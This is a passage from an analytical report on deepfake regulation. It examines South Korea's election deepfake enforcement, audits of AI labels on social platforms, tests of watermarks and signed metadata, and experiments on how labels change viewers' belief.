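A week before the 2026 vote, the count was still slightly below 2025's total, despite more staff and a much longer search. Even the projected 11,800 would be only about 12 percent above that total. The fakes may have become less common per day of campaigning, or local elections may interest fewer people. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

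The definition may also have widened. In April 2025 the NEC and an industry body told the big web portals that any possibility of misleading voters made a deepfake illegal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. If officials used a narrower definition in 2024, some posts they ignored then would have counted a year later.

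The effect of a definition is clearest in the 2022 figures. The NEC gave a member of parliament totals for all illegal online posts in the four national votes from 2022 to 2025, and Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that 10,898 of them were deepfakes. That equals the sum of the 2024 and 2025 counts, so none were counted in the two elections of 2022. Candidates were faking the president's endorsement that summer, but there was no deepfake offense for the NEC to count.

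Police investigations over deepfakes more than tripled from 2025 to 2026, but some of the increase may consist of cases that prosecutors would once have investigated. After a change in criminal procedure, the police handled all election crime for the first time in 2026. They investigated 8,192 people for election offenses of all kinds, twice as many as in the previous local elections, and deepfakes accounted for about 1 percent of them.

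### How fast the posts come down

According to the data given to parliament, Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete an illegal election post. Overseas platforms took 13.6 days, which is longer than the 13-day official campaign before the June 2026 vote.

These averages cover all 251,379 illegal posts from the four elections, and only about 4 percent of those were deepfakes. Most of the rest broke the rules on publishing opinion polls. Platforms may well treat a faked video of a candidate as more urgent than an improperly reported poll. But 11,105 posts were still online when the figures came out, some almost four years old. About nine in ten of the 11,105 were on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube.

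India tries to solve this problem with a deadline. Since February, platforms have had three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice, down from 36. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its "safe harbor" protection from liability for what its users post. Three hours is a legal limit, while the Korean figures are measured averages, so comparing them does not show that India is faster.

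India's three-hour removal deadline would help on the last day before a vote. But it is too short for anyone to check whether the government's notice is right, and a platform that could lose its legal protection has a strong incentive to delete the post without checking. South Korea removes posts much more slowly and still gets complaints about overreach. NEC officials say people ask why they interfere with posts made simply to support a candidate. India's deadline also starts only when the order arrives, so it does not help against a fake that nobody has noticed.

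### What a violation costs

Under South Korean law, breaking the 90-day ban carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, according to *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*, a report in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 on the NEC's 2025 warning. At a meeting in April 2026, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok promised to punish AI fakes as harshly as the law allows. A government press release on the meeting mentions a team of 596 at the prosecution service for election crimes.

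The risk for any one post looks small, since the police referred 26 people to prosecutors and there were more than 10,000 illegal posts. Even if all 26 were convicted and received the maximum fine, the fines would average about 126,000 won ($86) per post. The risk per person is higher because some people post many fakes, and publicity about seven-year sentences may frighten people who don't know how few are prosecuted. The police arrested 31 people over the 2026 elections, none of them for a deepfake offense, though one of the three arrests for spreading false information could have involved a deepfake.

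Candidates have more to lose than their supporters. Park Seong-jin, a candidate for mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted an AI-made news report in which a fake anchor announced that *Time* magazine had chosen Park as the person to lead the district. The NEC filed a criminal complaint on 9 February 2026, and Park withdrew two weeks later.

Under Brazil's rules, a candidate who uses a banned deepfake can lose the right to stand or, after winning, the office. Suppose a fake would raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 53 percent. Using it stops being worthwhile once the chance of a court taking the office away exceeds 3/53, or about 6 percent. For an outsider whose chance would rise from 5 to 8 percent, the threshold is 3/8, or about 38 percent. The penalty should therefore deter front-runners much more than candidates who expect to lose. It also requires evidence connecting the candidate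 to the fake, and anonymous supporters and hired intermediaries make that evidence harder to find.

That difficulty is just as great in South Korea. In May 2026 an AI-made picture spread of a man seen from behind, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market in a party jacket. He looked like Cho Kuk, a party leader who was standing in a parliamentary by-election. Cho's campaign denied making the picture, which people had viewed thousands of times by then. (South Korea once required large websites to verify their users' identities, but its Constitutional Court struck that rule down in 2012.)

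### The label or the ban

Almost all of South Korea's recorded enforcement must come from the ban. The ban covered the whole 2025 campaign, so all 10,510 posts counted that year were illegal even if labeled. In 2026 the ban began on 5 March, and the only known penalties for a missing label alone are the two fines from December 2025.

During the period when labels are required, spreading a false claim about a candidate through an unlabeled deepfake also brings a heavier sentence than an ordinary false claim, according to the NEC's casebook. Chinese courts have similarly treated a missing label as one element of fault. A label does not excuse a false claim in either country.

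A ban is easier to enforce than a labeling rule or a ban on deceptive fakes only, because officials need to establish only that a post is realistic, AI-made and meant for campaigning. They do not have to prove that it is false, as Chinese police do in rumor cases, or that it harmed a voter, as prosecutors must in Maryland. But the ban therefore also covers the picture of Cho shopping, which makes no obvious false claim about a policy or an opponent. Even a voter who discloses the use of AI cannot legally post such a picture in the last 90 days. Some Korean politicians want a softer approach because AI makes campaigning much cheaper, which would help candidates with little money most.

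The counts do not show whether the ban reduces deception. The NEC's total includes both affectionate fan videos and malicious fabrications, and a deletion request may come after most of the audience has seen the post. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expects clearer standards only after several more elections and court rulings.

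## Audits of which posts carry labels

Official totals leave out unlabeled posts that nobody found, so to measure labeling coverage, researchers have to collect posts, judge which are synthetic and check those for labels. They have done this several times on TikTok and Instagram since 2025, but apparently never on a Chinese platform.

### The 2026 audit of four platforms

In the largest recent audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues, a team in Maastricht and St. Gallen, searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords at the end of August 2026, using new accounts with no viewing history. Fifteen keywords concerned topics where a fake could cause public harm, such as "war", "explosion", "police", "migrants" and "trump". The other five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They collected 150 posts per keyword from each platform. After they removed duplicates, posts from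 before late August 2023 and posts with several pictures or videos, 10,722 posts remained.

The researchers then drew a random subsample of 500 posts to judge by eye, with 125 from each platform, 100 found through the risk keywords and 25 through the AI keywords. Three of them decided whether each picture or video was synthetic and, if so, whether it met the EU's definition of a deepfake. They judged each post as an inexperienced viewer would after watching it once at normal speed. The Digital Services Act also covers realistic fakes made without AI, so they counted those too. AI had probably produced 72 of the 75 deepfakes they found.

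Of the 75 deepfakes, 43 were found with the risk keywords, and only 14 of those (33 percent) had the platform's AI label. The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count includes labels that creators added themselves, and X and YouTube do not reveal who added a label. Deepfakes found with the AI keywords had labels more often, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also willing to label the post.

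Coverage was higher for a broader group of 141 posts, which included cartoons, fantasy scenes and other AI-made or 3D-rendered content that nobody would mistake for real. Of these, 58 percent had a platform label or a visible mark in the picture. The visible marks added little, because only 31 posts had one and 25 of those already had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. On 14 of the 31, the mark was only a small Gemini logo in the corner.

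The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, because a few reached very large audiences. The team collected posts that the platforms were recommending, which tend to be popular, so an ordinary deepfake probably reaches far fewer people. Two to four weeks later, three of the deepfakes had disappeared from TikTok and one from Instagram, and two of those four had labels.

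For the full set of 10,722 posts, the team recorded only whether each post had a label.

| Platform | Posts with a label, risk keywords | Posts with a label, AI keywords | Labels visible without a click | Labels added by the creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% | Unknown |

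The first two columns are not coverage rates, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were synthetic. X's figure of 1 percent could be low because X misses most AI content or because its users post less of it. In the judged subsample, 20 to 50 percent of the synthetic posts from risk keywords had a label or visible mark, depending on the platform, but the samples are too small to rank the platforms.

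In the full set, 9 percent of the risk-keyword posts had a label on average, which would be about 36 of the 400 posts in the subsample. If the subsample is typical, the 14 labeled deepfakes account for fewer than half of those labels, and the rest are on content that the researchers did not consider deceptive.

### How reliable the 33 percent is

The deepfake definition was hard to apply. For most of the subsample, two researchers judged each post, and on the question of whether it was a deepfake they agreed 84.3 percent of the time. Two people giving out the same verdicts at random would have agreed about 50.6 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

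(84.3 − 50.6) / (100 − 50.6) = 0.68

That is a respectable score for such a judgment, but it means that roughly one post in six was initially disputed. The researchers settled these disputes by discussion, which does not guarantee that the final answers are correct.

The number of deepfakes is also small. Since 14 of the 43 posts had labels, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 percent because of sampling error alone.

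The team called a post synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts that the team judged real or unclear. In each case, either the platform had caught a fake that the team missed, or it had labeled real footage. The true coverage would be higher than the estimated 33 percent if the missed fakes were labeled more often than that, and lower if they were labeled less often.

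Audits also miss posts that platforms have removed. If a platform deletes 50 of 100 deepfakes and labels 17 of the other 50, an audit finds coverage of 34 percent, although the platform has acted on 67 of the 100. Deepfakes that platforms deleted before late August could not appear in the sample.

The 33 percent therefore describes 43 recommended posts on certain topics at one moment, not whole platforms, where most posts are about other things. It may also be out of date, because platforms keep changing their systems. YouTube introduced a new internal detector in May 2026, and the share with labels rose sharply among posts uploaded from July onward.

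Instagram's rules have also changed since the audit. In August, Instagram required creators to label realistic AI video and audio but not images. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that on 2 December Meta extended the requirement to realistic AI images on Instagram and Facebook. Meta will now limit the reach of unlabeled posts that it detects and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. A creator can restore a post's reach by adding the label or asking for a review.

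The EU's grace period for older generators ended the same day. When the team collected its posts, EU law did not yet require many popular tools to mark their output, so the audit is best read as a baseline for measuring the AI Act's effect in a later audit.

EU law does not always require platforms or private users to label deepfakes, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not assess legal compliance, so the 29 unlabeled deepfakes cannot all be counted as violations.

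### Earlier audits

In early 2024, DiResta and Goldstein found no platform labels on 120 popular Facebook pages that posted many AI images, probably because Meta had not yet introduced labels.

Researchers at AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates platforms, searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags in June 2025 (Stanusch, Degeling et al., *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). The hashtags, such as #health, #history and #pope, were unrelated to AI. Two people judged whether each of the top 30 results was AI-generated. They did not see its caption or label, so a label could not influence them.

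About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. Stanusch and colleagues report that 58 percent of those posts had no label in the first round and 41 percent had none ten days later. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdowns by country and by type of video, which both imply that about 57 percent lacked a label in each round. The 41 percent may instead be the share that had labels. On Instagram, they found only 13 AI posts, three of them labeled.

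Only 17 percent of videos that mixed AI and real footage had labels, compared with 53 percent of fully synthetic videos. Mixed videos can be more deceptive because the real parts make the fake parts believable.

One clip in the audit came from a YouTube channel that specializes in AI-made explosions. The channel had labeled the video, which appeared to show a nuclear blast, and included a disclosure in the description. Someone then reposted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran, without the label or disclosure.

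AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* then examined TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary, fewer than half of these accounts' posts had any disclosure. Creators had labeled 30 percent and mentioned AI in the caption of another 12 percent, while TikTok had labeled 1 percent. Rijsbosch and colleagues also summarize Kuipers's 2025 master's thesis at Delft, which found labels on 52 percent of videos with an AI hashtag on YouTube Shorts and 38 percent of those on TikTok.

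| Period | Study | Posts examined | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | DiResta and Goldstein | 120 Facebook pages with many AI images | None |
| June 2025 | Stanusch and colleagues | AI posts under ordinary hashtags, TikTok | About 43%, including captions and hashtags |
| June 2025 | Stanusch and colleagues | AI posts under ordinary hashtags, Instagram | 3 of 13 |
| Mid-2025 | AI Forensics | Accounts that mass-produce AI videos, TikTok | 43%, including captions |
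| 2025 | Kuipers | Videos with an AI hashtag | YouTube 52%, TikTok 38% |
| August 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues | Deepfakes from risk keywords, four platforms | 33%, platform labels only |
| August 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues | AI-made or 3D-rendered posts from all keywords, four platforms | 58%, including visible marks |

The table does not show a trend, because almost every row uses a different denominator. Kuipers started from videos whose creators had already mentioned AI, which should raise the rate. Stanusch and colleagues counted a hashtag as a disclosure, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not. Only the 2026 team singled out deepfakes.

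Rijsbosch and colleagues cautiously conclude that coverage of AI content has improved on earlier audits. I put less weight on this than on their other findings because a fifth of their subsample was collected using AI keywords, and those posts raise the 58 percent figure. The risk-keyword group is the closest match to the ordinary hashtags of 2025. Coverage of synthetic posts in that group ranged from 20 to 50 percent, which includes the 2025 figures for both TikTok and Instagram.

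All four platforms now let creators label their posts and also add labels automatically. Instagram's web version showed no labels in June 2025 but now does.

### Labels from creators and labels from platforms

The biggest change since 2025 is that TikTok and Instagram now apply most of the labels themselves. All but one of the labeled TikTok videos that Stanusch and colleagues found had a creator's label, although TikTok had emphasized in a risk report to the EU that it had labeled more than 4 million AI videos within a year. In the 2026 audit, creators had added only 37 percent of the labels on TikTok and 42 percent on Instagram.

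Automatic labeling by platforms should help most with careless posters. But most automatic labels rely on marks that a generator has left in the file, so a rise in the share of labels that platforms add may mostly reflect providers marking more of their output. In the same study's upload test, platforms still missed many files that had such marks.

Creators are probably least likely to label their own posts when they aim to deceive. Of the 43 deepfakes the team found using risk keywords, only one had a caption that mentioned AI.

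Platforms also need a way to correct automatic labels that are wrong. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, a review of 40 platforms' policies from 2025, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when a platform labeled human-made work as AI. YouTube now lets creators remove a label applied by its new detector, but not one based on firmer evidence such as metadata. This is a sensible division, though it lets a dishonest creator who has stripped the metadata remove the label.

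### Audits during elections

The European Commission's election guidelines recommend labels on deepfakes, so labeling ought to be most complete during campaigns. AI Forensics and its partners have checked this in several small audits covering the French elections of 2024 and 2026, the Polish election of 2025 and the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that most AI posts in these audits were unlabeled.

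The pattern fits the American count of AI-made political ads, most of which had no disclaimer. Campaign staff know they used AI, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation for them than for ordinary users. The European audits are too small to show whether coverage improved between 2024 and 2026.

### The missing audits of Chinese platforms

No independent researcher or newspaper appears to have published a comparable audit of Douyin, Xiaohongshu (also called Rednote), Weibo or Bilibili since the Labeling Measures took effect in September 2025. The available evidence consists of tests of the upload form, companies' statements and observers' impressions.

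In June 2026, a reporter for China Central Television tried to post videos on 12 platforms. The CAC had just required platforms to make every poster choose one of six options before publishing a short video: fiction, AI-generated, marketing, reposted, personal opinion or "no label needed". Ten platforms showed the options, but the shopping site JD and Baidu's publishing service, Baijiahao, let the reporter publish with one click. The test did not measure how many people answer honestly. Viewers never see the "no label needed" choice, so a video whose poster chose it falsely carries no visible label.

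On 31 August 2026, Douyin published an account of its first year under the Measures. It had moved the declaration to the first page of the upload process, begun suggesting the AI label when a file's metadata pointed to AI, and added a complaint category for missing labels. It also checks undeclared posts, labels those it suspects are AI-generated, and has gone back through old videos. These steps should raise coverage. Douyin writes that it wants to raise the rate at which creators declare AI content, but it does not disclose that rate.

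In February 2026, ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* described many AI videos without labels, including convincing landscapes and ancient towns that do not exist. It attributes this partly to clips from foreign generators such as Sora and Veo, which lack the metadata that Chinese platforms look for, and partly to competition, since no platform wants to be the strictest. That month Xiaohongshu announced that it would restrict the distribution of unlabeled AI posts, after users complained about realistic fakes of public figures, according to *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026). In early June, the Oxford China Policy Lab article still found many obviously AI-made videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video service.

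These impressions can't be turned into a rate, because people scrolling notice an unlabeled clip only if it looks fake, and nobody counted the labeled ones. But they make the most favorable reading of the CAC's figures, 99.8 percent coverage, unlikely. At that rate, only about one synthetic post in 500 would lack a label, and casual users would rarely come across one.

In September 2026, a *Legal Daily* reporter browsed AI-made micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, and came away with a somewhat better impression of labeling. 新浪财经's *记者调查：部分AI微短剧仍未标注AI* (2026) reports that most had a label and some did not, but gives no counts. Micro-dramas are openly fictional, so a missing label deceives few people.

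Viewers can also be deceived even when every post is labeled. In October 2026, a commentary in *Workers' Daily* described AI-generated boys called "Xiaohai" who wept on camera about poverty and single-parent homes. Older viewers bought goods to help them, and some took the train alone to visit one of the boys. The accounts had AI labels, but in small type that the intended audience overlooked or did not understand. An audit like the one in Maastricht would have counted these posts as correctly labeled.

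Nobody can yet say whether China's stricter rules produce higher label coverage than the EU's. The CAC's figure of 220 million flagged posts comes without a total for posts that needed labels, and the European figures come from samples too small and specific to describe a whole platform. Even good audits in both places would not isolate the effect of the law, because Chinese and European platforms have different users and receive content from different generators.

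A Chinese audit could follow the Maastricht method, with Chinese keywords and two people judging each post. A random sample of all posts would be better because it avoids the bias that keywords introduce. *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok*, by Ye, Mehta and colleagues, describes a student project that takes this approach. Auditors in China would have an advantage if platforms use the three grades of notice in the Labeling Measures, because they could tell from the screen whether metadata, the poster or the platform's own detection had produced each label.

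## Tests of watermarks and metadata

An auditor who finds an unlabeled fake can rarely tell why the label is missing. The generator may never have marked the file, the mark may have been lost later, or the platform may have ignored it. Researchers can separate these causes by generating files themselves, checking them for marks and then posting them.

Where a platform relies on marks to label posts, its coverage is roughly

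coverage = *m* × *s* × *r*

Let *m* be the share of synthetic files that leave the generator with a mark, *s* the share of those marks that survive until the upload, and *r* the share of surviving marks that the platform recognizes. The share of files that get a label is then *m* × *s* × *r*. If each share were 80 percent, only 51 percent of the files would get a label.

### How signed metadata and watermarks work

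Content Credentials rely on a digital signature. When a tool generates an image, it writes a record of what made the image and computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture does. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key that only the company holds. Checking software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature with the company's public key and looks the company up on a list of trusted signers. Nobody can forge the signature without the secret key, so a valid one is very strong evidence that the company signed the record. But anyone can delete the whole record, and the file then looks like one that never had it.

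Anyone can also write "AI-generated" into the unsigned metadata of a real photograph. China's implicit label is unsigned unless the provider uses the spare fields for a signature. A forger could therefore, in principle, get a platform to put a "confirmed" notice on real footage, although the Labeling Measures forbid forging labels.

To watermark an image, a generator shifts the pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector then measures how strongly the pattern is present. Whoever runs the detector has to choose how strong the pattern must be to count as a watermark. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more real pictures.

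Text watermarks are patterns in word choice. A language model usually has several plausible next words, and a key sorts them into favored and unfavored ones. The model chooses favored words more often than it otherwise would, and a detector with the key counts them. As an invented example, suppose the key favors half of all words and marked text uses favored words 60 percent of the time. A marked text of 200 words would contain about 120 favored words, a count that an unmarked text of that length would reach by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. A marked text of 20 words would contain about 12, which about one in four unmarked texts of that length would reach. This is presumably why the EU's Code of Practice, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), exempts text of under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from watermarking.

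### Which generators mark their output

The earliest broad count, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), predates the legal duties. The researchers asked 50 widely used image generators for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a tool refused the deepfake, they asked for the river Maas flooding Maastricht.

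Only 19 of the 50 generators (38 percent) put a machine-readable mark in their images, and five of those did so inconsistently. Nine added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it, for instance by paying for a subscription.

Marking was more common among large companies. Eight of the ten generators that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Twelve generators used metadata and eight used a watermark. Google's Gemini was the only one with both, and its metadata was not in the C2PA format, so apparently none of the 50 would have met the standard that the EU's Code later set. The team could find only watermarks with a public detector, so it would have missed private ones.

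Many large providers have since added marks. OpenAI began putting Content Credentials on images in 2024. It added SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, in May 2026, extended it to audio in July, and began marking text in the EU in October, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes a wider rollout of text watermarks and signed metadata in August. Anthropic's text marking applied worldwide, but at first only to models launched from 2 August, United Nations University reports.

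The newest figures come from an upload test that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran in September 2026 as part of their audit of four platforms. Of the ten popular tools they tried, all except Luma put machine-readable marks in their files. But the team found SynthID in only four of the 17 files: two from Gemini and one each from OpenAI and Runway. The others may contain private watermarks that the team's tools could not read. Older generators still had until December to comply.

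The two studies tested different mixes of tools, so the figures of 38 and 90 percent should not be read as a rise. The ten tools in the September test are mostly big names, and the most similar group in the 2025 study, companies with their own models, was already at eight in ten. Most of the unmarked images in 2025 came from small apps, which matter because someone who wants to deceive needs only one generator that leaves no mark. Nobody appears to have published a new count of those apps.

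### Which marks platforms recognize

For the upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each tool for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so there were 17 files. On 21 September they posted the files from empty accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube (videos only on YouTube) and waited 24 hours for an automatic label.

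The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Since the files came straight from the generators, no marks were lost before the upload, and *s* in the formula was 100 percent. Of the 59 uploads, 52 (88 percent) had machine-readable marks, and the platforms labeled 34 of those (65 percent). The other two labeled files came from Luma and had a visible logo but no machine-readable mark. One was on YouTube, whose new internal detector may have caught it.

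Eighteen of the 23 unlabeled uploads therefore had a readable mark that the platform did not act on. Stronger watermarks would not fix that.

The table compares these results with a test that Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos.

| Platform | Labeled in March (Indicator) | Labeled in September (Rijsbosch and colleagues) | Of these, files with Content Credentials |
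|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) | 7 of 11 |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) | 3 of 5 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – | – |

Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, found labels on 169 of 516 posts, or about a third. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved.

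Instagram went from worst to best in six months. The improvement is probably real, although the two tests used different files. Indicator took its files only from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and in September Instagram labeled all five files from those three companies. TikTok labeled three of its five and YouTube one of two, but these samples are too small to show much. Six of Instagram's 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which a viewer has to open.

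In the March results, LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognized OpenAI's and Meta's files but not Google's. This fits the 67 percent that both platforms scored. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, traced the misses to formats. Meta marked its images in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard. At that time, Instagram seemed to read the metadata field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn seemed to do the reverse. Indicator also found that the result depended on the device used to upload the file.

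So a platform tends to catch most of a company's output or almost none of it. This is easier to fix than random detector errors, and IPTC recommends that generators write both formats. The 59 uploads are also weaker evidence than 59 independent trials, because a second image from the same tool would probably have had the same result.

The format problem is worst when files cross borders. The files from Kling and HappyHorse had only the "AIGC" metadata field that China's standard prescribes, with the status code for confirmed AI content. The platforms labeled 4 of 11 such uploads, but 28 of 38 uploads with Content Credentials. The same problem presumably occurs in the other direction, since ChinaTalk attributed some of the unlabeled videos on Chinese platforms to foreign generators that don't add the Chinese field.

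### What survives a download

Synthetic clips often spread because people save them from one platform and post them on another. To see which marks remain after saving, the same team downloaded its posts before deleting them, as far as each platform allowed. Most of the original marks were gone, and those that remained were the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read.

When platforms convert uploads into their own sizes and formats, they create a new file and usually leave out the old metadata. They do this partly to save bandwidth and partly for privacy, since a photo's metadata can include where it was taken. Conversion changes each pixel only a little, so a watermark spread across the whole picture can remain detectable. The September test provides only weak evidence of this, because only four files had a SynthID watermark to begin with.

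When a picture loses its metadata but keeps its watermark, some information is still lost. A watermark can show that an OpenAI tool made a picture, while signed metadata can also record when and how. Providers can recover some of this information by fingerprinting. They compute an identifier from each output and store it, then compare a suspicious file's identifier with the stored ones. This requires only the picture itself, but the provider has to maintain a registry. IPTC notes that fingerprinting is optional in the EU's Code.

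TikTok was the only platform that consistently put its own AI label into the files people downloaded, both as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube did so for some posts.

A surviving watermark is useful to viewers only if the next platform looks for it. TikTok and YouTube name C2PA metadata among their detection methods, Instagram refers to "industry-standard" signals, and X does not disclose its methods. None of the four publicly names another company's watermark among its methods. If someone saves the fake flood clip from Instagram and posts it on X, the signed metadata will probably be missing, and X may not check for anything else.

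This could partly explain why labels were much rarer in the team's audit, where only 33 percent of the deepfakes on risky topics had one. If, hypothetically, half the marks in the upload test had disappeared before upload, the share of uploads labeled because of a mark would have fallen from 58 to 29 percent.

### How often detectors miss a watermark

*Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of 40 images from Meta's generator. Meta's tool recognized all 40 originals but missed 55 percent after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the watermark signal.

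That is a severe crop, and milder edits would probably do less damage. But people often crop pictures for innocent reasons, such as to fit a phone screen.

Journalists at the European Broadcasting Union found that Google's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google-generated image (EBU Spotlight, 2026). OpenAI, which uses the same watermark, says it survives screenshots better than metadata does. Both can be true, since a photo of a screen adds glare, blur and distortion that a screenshot does not. A single failure is also weak evidence of how often the detector errs.

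In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS ran the broadest test so far, examining 13 large providers, including Google, Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no public detection tool. Among the other six, only one company's tool recognized every image from its own generator.

These figures cover only misses, and the published results give no rate of false alarms. False alarms deserve as much attention, since a platform that checks millions of real photographs a day would mislabel thousands even if the rate were only 0.1 percent.

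A negative result is also easy to misread, because a real photograph and an unmarked fake both get one. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that "not detected" means only that the tool found none of the signals it supports. The picture may still come from an older OpenAI model or another company, or it may have lost its marks.

### Open-weight models and deliberate removal

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. The watermark is often added by separate software, so a user can run the model without it. In the 2025 study, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated images on the Hugging Face pages of five popular open models and found no marks on any of the images. Many apps built on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs also lacked the watermark those developers provide. Engineers are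 working on building the watermark into the model itself, which would make it harder to leave out.

The EU's marking duty applies to AI systems such as apps and websites, including open-source ones, but not to a model published on its own. When the Code of Practice was in its second draft, WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models. California's duty on model-hosting sites, which starts in January, addresses the same gap, but the sites cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

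People can also remove marks on purpose. Watermarks take more effort to remove than metadata, but EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have created tools they claim can remove SynthID watermarks. These tools may not remove a watermark completely, but someone trying to deceive only needs to weaken the signal below the detector's threshold.

Public detectors may make this easier. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) describes a "detection dilemma" in which a detector becomes easier to circumvent as more people can use it. The Code nevertheless makes detectors for images, audio and video public by default and allows restricted access only for text watermarks. Its drafters had a reasonable motive, since a detector limited to a few experts would not help someone wondering whether a flood video is real.

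The same article argues that the Code undervalues forensic detection, which looks for traces that generators leave by accident, so it needs no mark. It may be the only technical option against people who strip marks or use tools that don't add them. Forensic detection is not reliable yet. Nvidia released a forensic video detector for newsrooms in the summer of 2026, and EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demo.

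### China's metadata and the EU's two layers

China chose metadata mainly because smaller platforms can handle it. In the September test, most metadata was lost after passing through a single platform, which partly supports critics of that choice. But those platforms had no legal duty to preserve it. Chinese platforms must update the label, and TikTok's downloads suggest that this is technically feasible on a large scale. If they all comply, the label can pass from one platform to the next even though metadata is easily lost.

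A phone recording of a screen still breaks that chain. The EU's second layer, the watermark, may survive the recording, at least if the clip came from one of the large generators that use both layers. But platforms do not have to look for watermarks, and in September they ignored marks in about a third of the uploads that had them. The interoperable detection the Code asks of its signatories should make checking easier for platforms that want to do it.

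No published test appears to cover the labeling chain in China, or what happens in any country when a file is reposted on a second platform. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by posting marked files on Douyin or Instagram, downloading them, posting them on another service and counting the labels.

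## Experiments on how labels change belief and sharing

A displayed label reduces deception only if viewers then believe the clip less or stop sharing it. Researchers have tested this mostly with online surveys that randomly assign people to see the same post with or without a label. Labels usually lower belief in a fake modestly and have less effect on sharing. They can also change what people think of unlabeled posts.

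### How much a label lowers belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process labels, which describe how an image was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. In two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023, each participant saw one post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. After a short unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

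Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, surveyed 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts and rated whether the event in each had really happened. Six posts had real news photographs and six had AI-made or AI-altered images, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. In two of the study's three groups, three of the six AI images had labels.

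The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary from person to person. A drop of 0.27 moves a typical participant from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 39th percentile. In the German study, this drop was about 9 points on a 100-point scale.

| Label | Sample | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | US, October 2023 | −0.14 |
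| "False" | US, October 2023 | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | US, October 2023 | −0.27 |
| Digitally altered, could mislead | US, December 2023 | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, could mislead | US, December 2023 | −0.34 |
| "AI-generated" | Germany, April 2025 | −0.27 |
| "Misleading", with a note that AI was involved | Germany, April 2025 | −0.28 |

In the American study, the plain "AI-generated" label had the weakest effect, and labels that combined both kinds of information had the strongest. In the German study, the wording made no difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful, without thinking about its exact meaning.

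The wording matters for the law because China's standard label and the EU's icons are both process labels, which mark content as made by AI and leave viewers to decide whether to believe it.

### Deepfake videos that viewers know are fake

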